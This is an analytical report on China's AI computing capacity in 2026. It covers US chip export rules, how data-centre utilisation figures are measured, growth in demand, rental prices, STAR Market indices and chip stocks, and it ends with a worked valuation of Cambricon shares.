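BIS eased the first restriction in January 2026. Sellers may ship no more than half as many of these chips to China and Macau as to American customers. Each buyer must pass checks, and the importer pays a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States, where an independent laboratory must test them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company no longer ships them but gave no reason.

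The latest rule took effect on 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits used in each calculation. An H200 scores about 16,000 (1,000 × 16), so the limit is about 750 H200s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a large customer's computing among several sites.

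Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, is exempt. BIS also added Brazil to the four Southeast Asian countries that now need licences, and exempted companies that have US headquarters or parents and meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

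The foundry provisions tighten a rule from January 2025. Foundries and packagers must assume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and designers from restricted countries now have fewer ways to prove otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to get dies from TSMC through an intermediary, which makes it more dependent on SMIC.

The new rule's restrictions on renting out computing capacity may not last. BIS previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing such capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it supported a bill that would have given it the power to regulate this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered such rentals. It is accepting comments until 19 January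 2027.

### Controls that restrict supply and create demand

Restrictions affect supply at almost every stage. SMIC lacks the best lithography machines, Huawei has had to develop its own memory, and neither can use TSMC freely. As a result, buyers of Chinese chips pay more and wait longer.

The same restrictions give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise struggle to win. Orders for the 950DT surged after the November rule, 聯合新聞網 reports. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the rule to hurt China's AI industry in the short term but to speed up domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. Nvidia warned investors in its August quarterly report that its absence from Chinese data centres was helping competitors gain customers and developers. Bernstein, a research firm, forecasts that Huawei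 will take more than half of the Chinese AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8 percent.

Washington is only partly responsible for that shift. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, Reuters reported. The number may be too high, since Nvidia's $2.4 billion of quarterly sales would come to only $4,000 a chip, a fraction of the normal price. If the stock does exist, most of it must have been unsold or paid for at another time. Its 16-bit peak would be about 600 EFLOPS, equal to nearly a quarter of China's official capacity and to more than a million of the 950DT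 chips that Huawei's customers are waiting for.

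## How much of the capacity is used?

Published figures for how much of China's AI computing capacity is used range from under 20 percent to more than 70 percent, mainly because they measure different things. The most informative national count puts use at 37 percent in 2025, but it leaves out most of the country's accelerators. Large clusters with Nvidia or Huawei chips are close to fully booked, while many of the small centres that local governments built have few customers.

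### Four measures of the same centre

Suppose a computing centre has room for 1,000 accelerators and has installed 800. On average, customers rent 480 of them, and 320 are working at any given moment. Those 320 run at 45 percent of their rated speed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 800 installed out of 1,000 places | 80% |
| Capacity sold | 480 rented out of 800 installed | 60% |
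| Time in use | 320 working out of 800 installed | 40% |
| Calculations achieved against peak | 45% of 320, or 144, out of 800 | 18% |

The operator could advertise 80 percent and a critic could report 18 percent, and both would be correct. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), a Chinese commentary by 心智观察所, adds another measure, the share of installed machines that are switched on.

Fang Lei, chairman of the computing provider DataCanvas (九章云极), told China Securities Journal (2026) that most customers rarely use more than 20 percent of a rented GPU in a single line of work, unless they develop foundation models. He compared them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. Fang sells computing by the amount consumed, so he has a commercial reason to make this point.

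### Where the published figures come from

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4%, June 2026 | MIIT | Rack occupancy in computing facilities of all kinds |
| 36.8%, 2025 | CAICT | Card-hours used out of card-hours available |
| About 30% | Inspur's AI research institute | Average use of AI centres, without a published definition in the accounts that cite it |
| Under 30%, June 2026 | A Tencent Cloud manager | Rated computing left after losses in efficiency and load |
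| Up to 80% idle | Probably local media in 2025 | New capacity, without a definition of "idle" |

MIIT announced the first figure on 20 July. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives it as the rack occupancy rate of all computing facilities nationwide, so it includes ordinary data centres, and a rack counts as occupied even if its machines are idle. Global Times called it an "overall utilization rate", which makes it sound like a measure of how much computing the machines do. Occupancy also varies by region, and CAICT found that it was above 75 percent in only seven provinces, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026).

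CAICT's figure is in card-hours, with one card-hour meaning one accelerator available or in use for one hour. China had about 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025 and used 1.4 billion, according to 科技四少's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), a commentary relaying CAICT's data. But 434,000 accelerators would provide 3.8 billion card-hours in a year (3.8 billion ÷ 8,760), and Chinese buyers acquired more than 2.7 million accelerators in 2024 alone. To supply the 788 EFLOPS that Huanqiu reported for mid-2025, each of those 434,000 would have needed a peak of 1.8 PFLOPS, nearly twice that of an H100.

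The count must therefore leave out most of the country's accelerators. The Chinese term for the available hours, 共算量, could mean "shared computing", which would limit the count to capacity that owners offer to others, or it could be a misprint for 供算量, "supplied computing". If CAICT left out the clusters that internet companies run for themselves, the national average could be much higher. For example, another two million accelerators in use 70 percent of the time would raise it from 37 to 64 percent.

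The 30 percent figure from Inspur's institute is harder to interpret because sources describe it differently. 赛格大道 reports it as the average rate at which AI centres use their computing capacity, while Guo Jin's *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026), an opinion piece for the business news outlet Yicai, presents it as average GPU utilisation in 2025. 科技四少 treats it as independent support for the Tencent Cloud figure, but the agreement is weak evidence unless both figures measure the same thing.

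The claim that up to 80 percent is idle has the weakest basis. According to 心智观察所, it spread in China after JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cited an outside estimate of that size for the country's data centres. The report relies entirely on open sources. The number probably comes from a 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review*, which attributed it to local publications. As TechRadar relays it, the article applied the number only to newly built computing capacity. China's official AI capacity has more than tripled since mid-2025, so even an accurate figure from then would be a poor guide to late 2026. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the fact that 71.4 percent of the racks contain machines, unless "idle" refers to the machines' workload.

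Guo contrasts China's 36.8 percent with a vacancy rate of about 1 percent in North American data centres. Vacancy measures empty space, so the nearest Chinese equivalent is the 28.6 percent of racks without machines. The difference is still large, but much smaller than Guo suggests.

### What the 30 percent formula contains

The Tencent Cloud figure comes with a formula, so it is possible to see what it includes. Zhang Jin, a general manager at the company, presented it at an industry summit in Shanghai, which MWC Shanghai's *The Intelligent Data Centre Summit* (2026) lists for 26 June. 科技四少 gives it as:

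Productive computing = rated computing × efficiency × load

Efficiency is how fast the accelerators run when they have work, and Zhang put the average at 0.6. Load is how fully the work occupies them, and he put that at 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.3, or 30 percent.

In a centre rated at 1,000 PFLOPS, 500 PFLOPS are idle at any given time. The other 500 run at 60 percent efficiency and deliver 300, so 200 more are lost in working machines, for a total shortfall of 700. 科技四少 concludes that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on computing goes to idle capacity, but by Zhang's numbers the figure is 50 yuan.

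More customers could not close the whole gap either. If every accelerator had work at all hours, the same centre would deliver 600 PFLOPS. The 0.6 factor is high if it means a share of peak speed, since CAICT's survey put a fairly good training cluster at 40 to 50 percent. An average of 30 percent would then be 60 to 75 percent of what a busy, well-run training cluster achieves.

Tencent Cloud blames three engineering problems for lost computing:

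- **Networks.** Losing 0.1 percent of the data packets during training can cut computing efficiency by about half.
- **Memory.** Inference leaves small gaps in a card's memory, so a new task may not fit even when the memory isn't full.
- **Waiting.** A model first processes the user's prompt and then generates its answer. As the two phases alternate, parts of the chip have nothing to do.

Computing centres with the same hardware can differ markedly in output depending on who runs them, says Wang Yue, who heads CAICT's work on computing centres and energy, 聯合新聞網 reports. She also cites how centres divide tasks between cards and recover from faults as factors.

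The 0.5 for load is possible even if every machine has a customer, because a company that serves users directly needs enough accelerators for its busiest hours. If its traffic is at the peak for eight hours a day, at half the peak for another eight and at a tenth for the remaining eight, average load is 53 percent. Huanqiu reported that speakers at a Huawei Cloud event put the average use of inference pools below 30 percent and blamed such swings. Huawei sells software that fills the quiet hours with other work, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem.

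### How fast demand is growing

China's daily token use rose about 1,400-fold, from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures cited by 科技四少. MIIT spokesman Xie Cun attributes the growing need for AI computing to models and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps (中国电子报, 2026).

Demand for computing grew much more slowly than the number of tokens. Guo puts its growth at four to five times a year, which would be 16 to 25 times over two years. A token from a small, efficient model takes far less computing than one from a large model, and the 2024 base was tiny. Tokens are still becoming the industry's preferred unit because providers charge for model access by the token (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push*, 2026). Token counts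 measure a centre's output, but using them to work out how many new chips are needed requires an estimate of the computing each token requires.

Investment by the largest private companies is stronger evidence, because they mostly spend their own money and use much of the capacity themselves. 赛格大道 gives the following amounts for 2026 but does not cite company filings.

| Company | Planned spending in 2026 (yuan) |
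|---|---|
| ByteDance | At least 300 billion |
| Alibaba | More than 200 billion |
| Tencent | About 180 billion, a conservative estimate |

The total of at least 680 billion yuan (about $101 billion) is close to MIIT's five-year total for information infrastructure, which averages 760 billion yuan a year. Not all of the money is spent on accelerators, and some is spent abroad. ByteDance alone has invested more than $2.1 billion in Johor, Malaysia, according to 赛格大道. Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (November 2025) forecast a smaller sum, but only for data centres.

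Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost no card in the company's cloud servers was idle, 赛格大道 reports. Wu wants to justify his spending plans, but his claim is consistent with Alibaba's investment and the long waits for Huawei's chips. It is also consistent with Zhang's efficiency figure, because a card in use may still run well below its rated speed.

### Rental prices

Rental prices have moved in different directions depending on the equipment. The market for rented GPUs collapsed after the rush to build in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. By 2026 the best equipment was scarce again. Guo reports that some high-end cards resell for 70 percent of their original price after five years of depreciation. Small centres are in a price war. The resale prices and the price war suggest that demand is strong for high-end cards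 but weak at small centres.

DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for 312 trillion calculations a second sustained for one hour, according to China Securities Journal. That is the rated 16-bit speed of Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020. A customer who would keep an A100 busy only 20 percent of the time pays an average of 3.6 yuan an hour, while one who would keep it fully busy pays 18. An ordinary lease priced between the two would be cheaper for the second customer. Comparing published prices therefore requires knowing both the chip and the billing method.

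### Forecasts from companies that sell servers

In September 2026 the research firm IDC and Inspur forecast that AI agents would cause an exponential rise in token use and drive the growth of computing capacity (China Daily). Inspur sells the servers that would meet this demand, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast. Its institute's estimate of 30 percent current utilisation deserves somewhat more trust on that count, because low utilisation weakens the case for buying more servers.

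Guo, who draws on IDC and Inspur among other sources, gives a forecast of 50.3 percent annual growth in AI computing capacity from 2025 to 2030. At that rate, the official 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 would grow to about 12,200 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, well above MIIT's target of 9,800. The forecast is for installed capacity, some of which could go unused.

Guo also finds a shortage by comparing a market estimate that China would need about 2,577 EFLOPS of high-end AI computing in 2026 with the 2,185 EFLOPS available in June. This comparison is flawed because it counts all installed capacity as high-end. By September the official total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, which by the same comparison would mean there was no shortage, yet customers still waited about a year for Huawei's newest chip.

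### Why shortage and idle capacity coexist

*算力供给：短缺与闲置并存* (2026), published in Banyuetan, a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, calls the central problem a structural mismatch. Customers want particular chips in large, reliable clusters, but much of the capacity on offer doesn't meet those requirements.

Some of the empty space cannot hold AI equipment. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2026 that older data centres were often unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder*. A rack of AI servers can draw as much power as 40 standard racks, and it needs stronger floors and more cooling. These limits explain much of the gap in rack occupancy, but they do not explain why owners cannot rent out some accelerators they have already installed.

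The choice of chip matters more for those. According to Guo, centres with Nvidia's or Huawei's accelerators have more orders than they can serve, while most with lesser brands stand idle. *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, similarly complained on 25 November that companies backed by local governments had bought mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with larger models, and that moving customers' programs to them was difficult and expensive (etnet, 2026).

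Software widens the difference between brands, because adapting a program can cost more than the cheaper computing saves. 心智观察所 argues that a cluster of 1,000 cards with slow links and crude scheduling can do less useful work than a well-tuned cluster of 200. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit the engineering losses that Zhang and Wang describe.

Cluster size limits what a centre can sell. Guo gives ranges for each size, though without saying how he measures utilisation.

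| Cluster | Reported use |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 accelerators or more | Over 70% of racks occupied, with servers at 25–40% |
| About 1,000, leading projects | 60–85% |
| About 1,000, most state-owned or western projects | 25–45% |
| Under 500 | No figure; most lose money |

The large clusters appear to be used less than the leading medium-sized ones, although Guo says that centres with top brands run near capacity. The difference may arise because his figures for large clusters measure calculations performed, while those for medium clusters measure time in use or capacity sold. Even a fully booked training cluster could easily deliver only 25 to 40 percent of its peak performance.

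Low occupancy and low use can also occur together. *Science and Technology Daily*, as cited by 心智观察所, found that a centre in western China with about 1,000 accelerators had filled less than half of its racks and was using less than 30 percent of the servers in them. The centre was therefore using less than 15 percent of the computing capacity it had room for.

Distance explains less of the unused capacity than many commentators suggest, and it mainly hurts centres with no other advantages. Guo estimates that western China has 32.6 percent of the country's AI computing but only 11 percent of the demand, while the east has 55.9 percent of the computing and 74 percent of the demand. He reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, but training and chatbots can tolerate that, and remote Ulanqab attracts the largest AI companies.

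Many centres were also designed for training new models, which most customers do not need to do. Local governments planned them in 2023 and 2024, when developers were training many new models. After DeepSeek released a capable model that others could use freely, more companies chose to adapt and run existing models. A centre takes two to three years to build, so some opened after this change. Small centres are often large enough for running models (inference), but they need software and support staff as well as chips, and they must respond quickly.

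Inexperienced owners make all of this worse. CAICT found that use varied widely between centres and singled out those built by local governments or state-owned companies. AIwire (2025) quotes Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, blaming newcomers who built facilities unsuited to current needs. Guo says many local governments still treat computing centres like property, putting up the building and waiting for tenants. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* partly blames competition between governments, which also left China with fragmented systems.

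That fragmentation makes idle capacity hard to pool. In April 2026 MIIT proposed "computing banks", where companies could deposit unused capacity for others to borrow. Ying Zhiwei, a vice-president of Hygon, warned that the banks would need a common unit, because incompatible hardware is like money in different currencies (聯合新聞網).

Rapid growth also leaves some capacity temporarily unused, because a new centre needs time to test its machines and find customers. About 16 percent of the capacity in September 2026 was less than three months old. If all of it were still idle and all older capacity were fully used, average use would be 84 percent. New capacity can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between full use and the average of about 37 percent.

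### Which measure should guide new building?

The best measure is the share of card-hours that customers pay for, and the price they pay, broken down by chip, cluster size and region. A company that plans to add 10,000 Huawei accelerators needs to know whether similar clusters are full. The national average is little help, because it is lowered by empty centres whose chips are too poor to meet its customers' needs.

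Rack occupancy is useful for deciding whether to construct another building, if the empty racks could hold AI servers. The ratio of calculations achieved to peak capacity is useful to engineers. If Zhang's average is right, raising efficiency from 0.6 to 0.7 would add as much computing as about 430 EFLOPS of new chips running at the old efficiency, slightly more than China added in the third quarter of 2026.

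Advance orders are the best sign of whether the next centre will find customers. Guo reports that customers have already reserved 70 to 80 percent of the capacity at the leading commercial projects. Paratera, which rents out computing power, reported utilisation of 90 to 95 percent in 2025, and 科技四少 says that leading firms have orders booked into 2028. This demand supports more construction by operators with good chips and committed customers, but not another small centre in a city where the existing one is half empty.

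## What do the stock indices contain, and how have they moved?

No stock index measures China's computing buildout as a whole. Huawei, the largest supplier of Chinese accelerators, is unlisted, so investors buy shares in its suppliers and rivals to profit from its growth. The usual stand-in is the STAR 50, an index of 50 companies on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies. The index nearly doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, then lost about four-fifths of that gain by the end of October. On 2 December 2026 it was about 41 percent above its end-2024 level, while the Shanghai Composite, the exchange's broad index, was up 9 percent over the same period.

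### How providers build a thematic index

A thematic index follows companies in one line of business, and the provider's rules decide which companies count. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Methodology of SSE STAR Artificial Intelligence Application Premium Selected Index* (2026) is a recent example. The exchange selects the members as follows:

1. It starts with STAR Market shares that have traded for more than six months, or three months for the five most valuable companies. Companies under a delisting warning are out.
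2. It drops the tenth of these shares with the lowest turnover over the past year.
3. It drops companies with a grade of C or below for environmental, social and governance standards.
4. It keeps companies that develop AI models, make devices that run them, or sell software and services based on them.
5. It ranks the rest by average market value over the past year and takes the 30 largest.

None of the categories in step 4 covers data centre chips, even though the index has "artificial intelligence" in its name. An investor who bought it to bet on computing centres would mostly own companies that might become the centres' customers.

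The exchange limits each member to 10 percent of the index. It reviews the list every six months under the Chinese version of its rules, but quarterly under the English version. Between reviews, a stock can exceed the limit if it outperforms the rest of the index. Suppose a fund tracking the index is worth 100 billion yuan and holds 10 billion of one chipmaker, whose price then rises by half while the other holdings stay flat. The holding is now worth 15 billion out of 105 billion, or 14.3 percent. At the next review, the fund must sell 4.5 billion yuan of the shares to return to 10 percent, regardless of its managers' view of the company.

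Changes in an index's membership also force the funds that track it to trade. In late 2024 one STAR 50 fund held 110.2 billion yuan, according to *“硬科技”核心*, an analysis on China Securities Journal's website. If a company had joined the index at a weight of 2 percent, that fund alone would have had to buy about 2.2 billion yuan of the company's shares. Other investors can anticipate these trades because the exchange announces changes in advance. It announced the latest STAR 50 changes on 28 August 2026, two weeks before they took effect, according to Securities Times' *STAR 50 Set for a Material Adjustment, Effective from September 14* (2026).

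### Four measures of the AI boom

| Measure | What it can hold | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng SCHK AI Infrastructure Index | 40 companies listed in Hong Kong that supply chips, electronic equipment and other AI hardware | Suppliers listed only on the mainland |
| STAR chip design index | STAR Market companies that design chips | Server makers, optical suppliers and data centre operators |
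| STAR 50 | 50 STAR Market companies in many fields | Companies on other boards, including most large server makers |
| Jefferies' basket | 33 Chinese AI stocks that the broker selected | Unclear without a list of members |

The Hang Seng index comes closest to a dedicated measure of computing infrastructure. It limits each member to 15 percent of the index and requires average daily turnover of at least HK$20 million ($2.55 million) over six months, according to Structured Retail Products' *HSIL introduces AI focused equity benchmark with fixed 40 stock universe*. But it began on 31 July 2026, after the STAR 50's strongest months. Any earlier values would be reconstructed by the provider, which already knew which industries had done well when it wrote the rules.

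AI chip designers can also be a small part of a chip index. In August 2024 the largest members of the STAR chip design index were Cambricon (12.91 percent), the memory-interface designer Montage (10.52 percent) and Hygon (10.47 percent), according to JRJ Finance's *上证科创板芯片设计主题指数上涨0.89%,前十大权重包含芯原股份等* (2024). Cambricon and Hygon, the two accelerator designers, together made up less than a quarter of the index. The top ten also included designers of chips for television boxes, cameras and headphones. These weights predate most of the boom and have probably changed a great deal since.

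The STAR 50 is broader still. The five companies that joined in September 2026 included Insta360, which makes action cameras, and Raytron, which makes thermal imaging equipment. Two others, the connector maker Huafeng Technology and the chip packager SJ Semiconductor, supply the AI industry. Cambricon, Hygon and SMIC trade on the STAR Market, so the index reflects demand for domestic chips reasonably well. It can't include Inspur, Sugon or the three state telecom operators, because their mainland shares trade on other boards.

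Jefferies reported on 13 January 2026 that the combined market value of its 33 stocks had grown by about $732 billion in a year, according to *China's fresh tech surge powers stock rally despite fragile economic growth* (Yu, 2026). This increase is not the same as a return, because a company's market value also grows when it issues new shares, and it can't be converted to a percentage without the starting value.

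### Suppliers to American data centres

The largest optical suppliers, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, are not in the STAR indices because they trade on ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for growth companies. They make transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light so that servers can exchange data over fibre. Both earn a substantial share of their revenue in the United States, according to China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026), which is based on a Reuters report. More than four-fifths of Innolight's 2024 sales were outside mainland China (company accounts). Its share price therefore depends heavily on how much computing capacity American companies build.

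News about US policy can move shares in these companies and in the chipmakers in opposite directions. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 (he later returned), and investors expected Congress to take a harder line on China without him. The next day Innolight and Eoptolink fell, partly because the US government was considering a ban on imports of new Chinese transceivers. Cambricon rose and was on course for a weekly gain of about 22 percent, compared with 7 percent for Hygon.

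A general "China AI" index that holds both groups can rise for two different reasons. Optical suppliers gain when Americans build data centres and are willing to buy Chinese parts, while Cambricon gains when Chinese companies can't get American chips. Only the second reason has much to do with China's own computing centres.

### Returns since the end of 2024

The table gives closing levels, without dividends. The figures for 19 June, 30 October and 26 November 2026 are calculated from percentage changes.

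| Date | STAR 50 | Change since end of 2024 | Shanghai Composite | Change since end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 989 | – | 3,352 | – |
| 31 December 2025 | 1,344 | +36% | 3,969 | +18% |
| 19 June 2026 | 1,911 | +93% | 4,092 | +22% |
| 30 October 2026 | 1,165 | +18% | 3,599 | +7% |
| 26 November 2026 | 1,170 | +18% | 3,477 | +4% |
| 30 November 2026 | 1,422 | +44% | 3,674 | +10% |
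| 2 December 2026 | 1,398 | +41% | 3,668 | +9% |

The Shanghai Composite has included STAR Market shares since July 2020, according to SHINE's *SSE benchmark index calculation to be improved*, so the comparison slightly understates the gap between technology stocks and the rest of the market.

Much of the gain came in short bursts. In August 2025 the STAR 50 rose 28 percent and the STAR chip index 35 percent, according to *科创板投资手册* (2025), a Chinese broker's handbook to the STAR Market. Over the other eleven months of that year the STAR 50 gained about 6 percent. The rally resumed in 2026, and by 19 June the STAR 50 was up 42.2 percent for the year, against 3.1 percent for the Shanghai Composite. Fok (2026) reported in *China AI rally broadens as funds move past overvalued first-tier winners* that some fund managers by then considered the most obvious winners overvalued and were buying companies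 that benefited less directly from AI.

The STAR 50 fell 39 percent between 19 June and the end of October, three times the loss on the Shanghai Composite. Ge (2026) reports in *Chart of the Day* that AI chip stocks slid in late October even though Hygon and Cambricon had both announced strong growth in revenue and profit. Investors across the technology sector had begun to doubt the returns on AI spending.

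### The new chip listings

Several accelerator designers sold shares to the public for the first time during the boom.

| Company | Market and first day | Money raised | First-day change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | STAR Market, 5 December 2025 | About 8 billion yuan | +425% |
| MetaX | STAR Market, 17 December 2025 | About 4.2 billion yuan | +693% |
| Biren | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | About HK$5.6 billion | +76% |
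| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | About HK$3.7 billion | +8% |

The first-day gains brought the companies no extra money. Moore Threads sold about 15 percent of its shares for 8 billion yuan, which valued the whole company at roughly 54 billion. Its market value reached about 280 billion by the end of its first trading day, but the company still had only the 8 billion from the share sale to spend on chips.

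Part of the difference between Shanghai and Hong Kong comes from the supply of shares. The four companies sold between about 10 and 15 percent of their stock, and in Shanghai some large buyers had to keep their shares for a time, so ordinary investors were competing for a small number. The STAR Market has no daily price limit during a share's first five trading days, so a shortage can raise the price immediately. Chinese law bars investors who held stock before a listing from selling it for a year. More shares of Moore Threads and MetaX should reach the market when that year ends in December 2026, although controlling shareholders have to wait longer.

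ChangXin Memory Technologies, which makes memory chips in Hefei, had a much larger listing. It went public in late July 2026 and became the most valuable company on the mainland exchanges, Global Times reports.

Index funds usually miss the first-day gains on new shares. The STAR Composite, which covers most of the board, adds most new shares only after 12 months, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Methodology of STAR 100 Index and STAR 200 Index to be Revised* (2025). The Shanghai Composite also adds them after a year, or after three months if the company is among the ten most valuable on the exchange. The exchange adopted this delay because new shares were 2.9 times as volatile as the index during their first year, according to Mondo Visione's *Shanghai Stock Exchange to revise compilation scheme for SSE Composite Index* (2020). Under the three-month rule, ChangXin would have become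 eligible around the end of October.

### Late November 2026

On Tuesday 24 November, China's anti-corruption authorities announced that they were investigating Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a strong supporter of the city's technology companies. They did not name any companies. On Wednesday, Biren fell 24.7 percent in Hong Kong, Iluvatar 18.5 percent and the foundry Hua Hong 17.3 percent. All three are based in Shanghai, which suggests that investors were worried about their ties to the city government.

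The investigation was probably not the only cause. According to *The Korea Times*, the American asset manager KraneShares also blamed broader weakness among Asian suppliers to the AI industry. *Study Times* published its criticism of local computing centres the same day. Hong Kong shares also have no daily price limit, while STAR Market shares can normally move no more than 20 percent in a day.

The political risk soon affected companies not yet listed. StepFun, an AI developer, and Infinigence, which supplies computing to AI developers, halted plans for Hong Kong listings, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*. Both companies had received support from a Shanghai state investment company. The securities regulator is also reviewing investments linked to Chen, including those of a $2.2 billion city fund, Reuters' sources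 said. Reuters has not established wrongdoing by any of the companies.

The recovery began on Friday 27 November. The STAR 50 was up 4.43 percent at midday, according to EconoTimes' *China Growth Shares Advance as Shanghai Composite Moves Above 3,600* (2026). That day the State Council called for state-backed funds to do more to steady the market and for companies to buy back more of their shares. The STAR Composite closed up 14.21 percent and ChiNext 11.61 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026). The STAR 50 rose about 15 percent, judging by its closing levels, with most of the gain in the afternoon.

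On Monday 30 November the STAR 50 gained another 5.63 percent, and an index of semiconductor shares rose 7.5 percent while bank shares fell, according to etnet's *《Ａ股行情》滬綜指放量收升1.89%，本月漲2.1%，兩市成交重上2萬億*. SJ Semiconductor and Huafeng, both recent additions to the STAR 50, rose by the daily limit of 20 percent. The STAR 50 finished November up more than 22 percent, with almost all of the gain coming in the last two trading days. On 26 November it had been within about 1 percent of its end-October level.

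The State Council's intervention probably explains when the rally started, and tighter US export controls help to explain which shares investors bought. Analysts quoted by Yicai Global on 1 December credited the rally to the export controls, but the timing fits the intervention better. The new US rule took effect on 19 November, and a week later the STAR 50 had gained almost nothing for the month. However, the State Council's promise to support the whole market does not explain why chip shares rose so much more than banks.

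The rally had stalled by the time the explanation appeared. On 1 December the STAR 50 fell about 3.5 percent and the Shanghai Composite lost 0.58 percent, according to RTTNews' *China Stock Market May Move Back To The Upside* (2026). The STAR 50 regained 1.9 percent on 2 December to close at 1,397.74, according to 中金在线's *科创50指数收盘涨近2% 华为昇腾概念股掀涨停潮* (2026). Reuters had reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. This reported shift is more direct evidence of demand than the US rule. Government buying may also have added to the gains, since trading surged in exchange-traded funds that the state often uses to support the market, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国A股震荡趋稳 国产晶片股带动科技股走强*.

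Shares fell again on Friday 4 December, when the Shanghai Composite lost 1.24 percent and ChiNext 4.48 percent, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Chinese shares fall as growth stocks lead declines* (2026). The optical suppliers fell most, with Innolight down 9.12 percent and Eoptolink 8.24 percent, while Cambricon and SMIC each lost less than 3 percent. RYT9's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นจีน* (2026), a Thai market report, attributes the decline to fading government support and caution before the leadership's year-end economic meetings.

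## What do share prices say about expected demand?

Investors buy a chipmaker's shares for its future profits. A rising price usually means they expect more profit, expect it sooner or will accept a lower return. Growing demand for computing can cause this, but so can the loss of a foreign rival or a promise of state support. In late November 2026, Cambricon's price made sense only if its profit grew by roughly half every year for five years. Meeting the official capacity target would produce very little of that growth.

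### From profits to a price

A share is worth the cash that its owner expects to receive, with later payments counting for less. If investors require a return of r a year, then:

Price = D1/(1 + r) + D2/(1 + r)² + D3/(1 + r)³ + …

D1 is the cash expected per share in the first year, D2 in the second, and so on. A payment of 100 yuan due in ten years is worth 39 yuan today at a required return of 10 percent, and 56 yuan at 6 percent. Investors allow for risk by lowering the payments they expect and by requiring a higher return. The share prices of fast-growing chipmakers are especially sensitive to the required return because most of the companies' expected profit is many years away.

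Suppose that Chinese buyers spend 400 billion yuan a year on accelerators and domestic chipmakers win 40 percent of it, or 160 billion. The chipmakers keep 30 percent of their sales as profit (48 billion), and investors pay 25 times profit, so the companies are worth 1.2 trillion yuan. Any one of these changes would raise their value to 1.5 trillion:

| What changes | From | To | Effect on the computing China buys |
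|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending on accelerators | 400 billion yuan | 500 billion yuan | Rises by about a quarter |
| Domestic share of spending | 40% | 50% | None, or a fall if domestic chips deliver less for the money |
| Profit margin | 30% | 37.5% | None if costs fell, but a fall if chipmakers raised prices |
| Required return | 10% | 9.2% | None |

The last row assumes that profits grow 6 percent a year and that companies pay them all out. The price is then profit divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate, so a small change in the required return changes the price a lot.

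Chinese chipmakers can grow only so much by gaining domestic market share. They took 41 percent of the domestic AI server market in 2025, according to IDC figures cited in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026). If they took the whole market and its size stayed constant, their sales would be only about 2.4 times as large.

### What Cambricon's price assumes

Yu reported that in January 2026 Cambricon traded at about 120 times forward earnings, the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. Such a high ratio normally falls as a company's growth slows. If it falls to 25 in five years, Cambricon pays no dividends and investors require a return of 10 percent a year, forward earnings per share would have to rise to about 7.7 times their January 2026 level.

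1. A share that costs 120 yuan has 1 yuan of expected profit behind it.
2. To return 10 percent a year, its price must reach 193 yuan in five years (120 × 1.1⁵).
3. At 25 times profit, a price of 193 yuan requires profit of 7.7 yuan a share.
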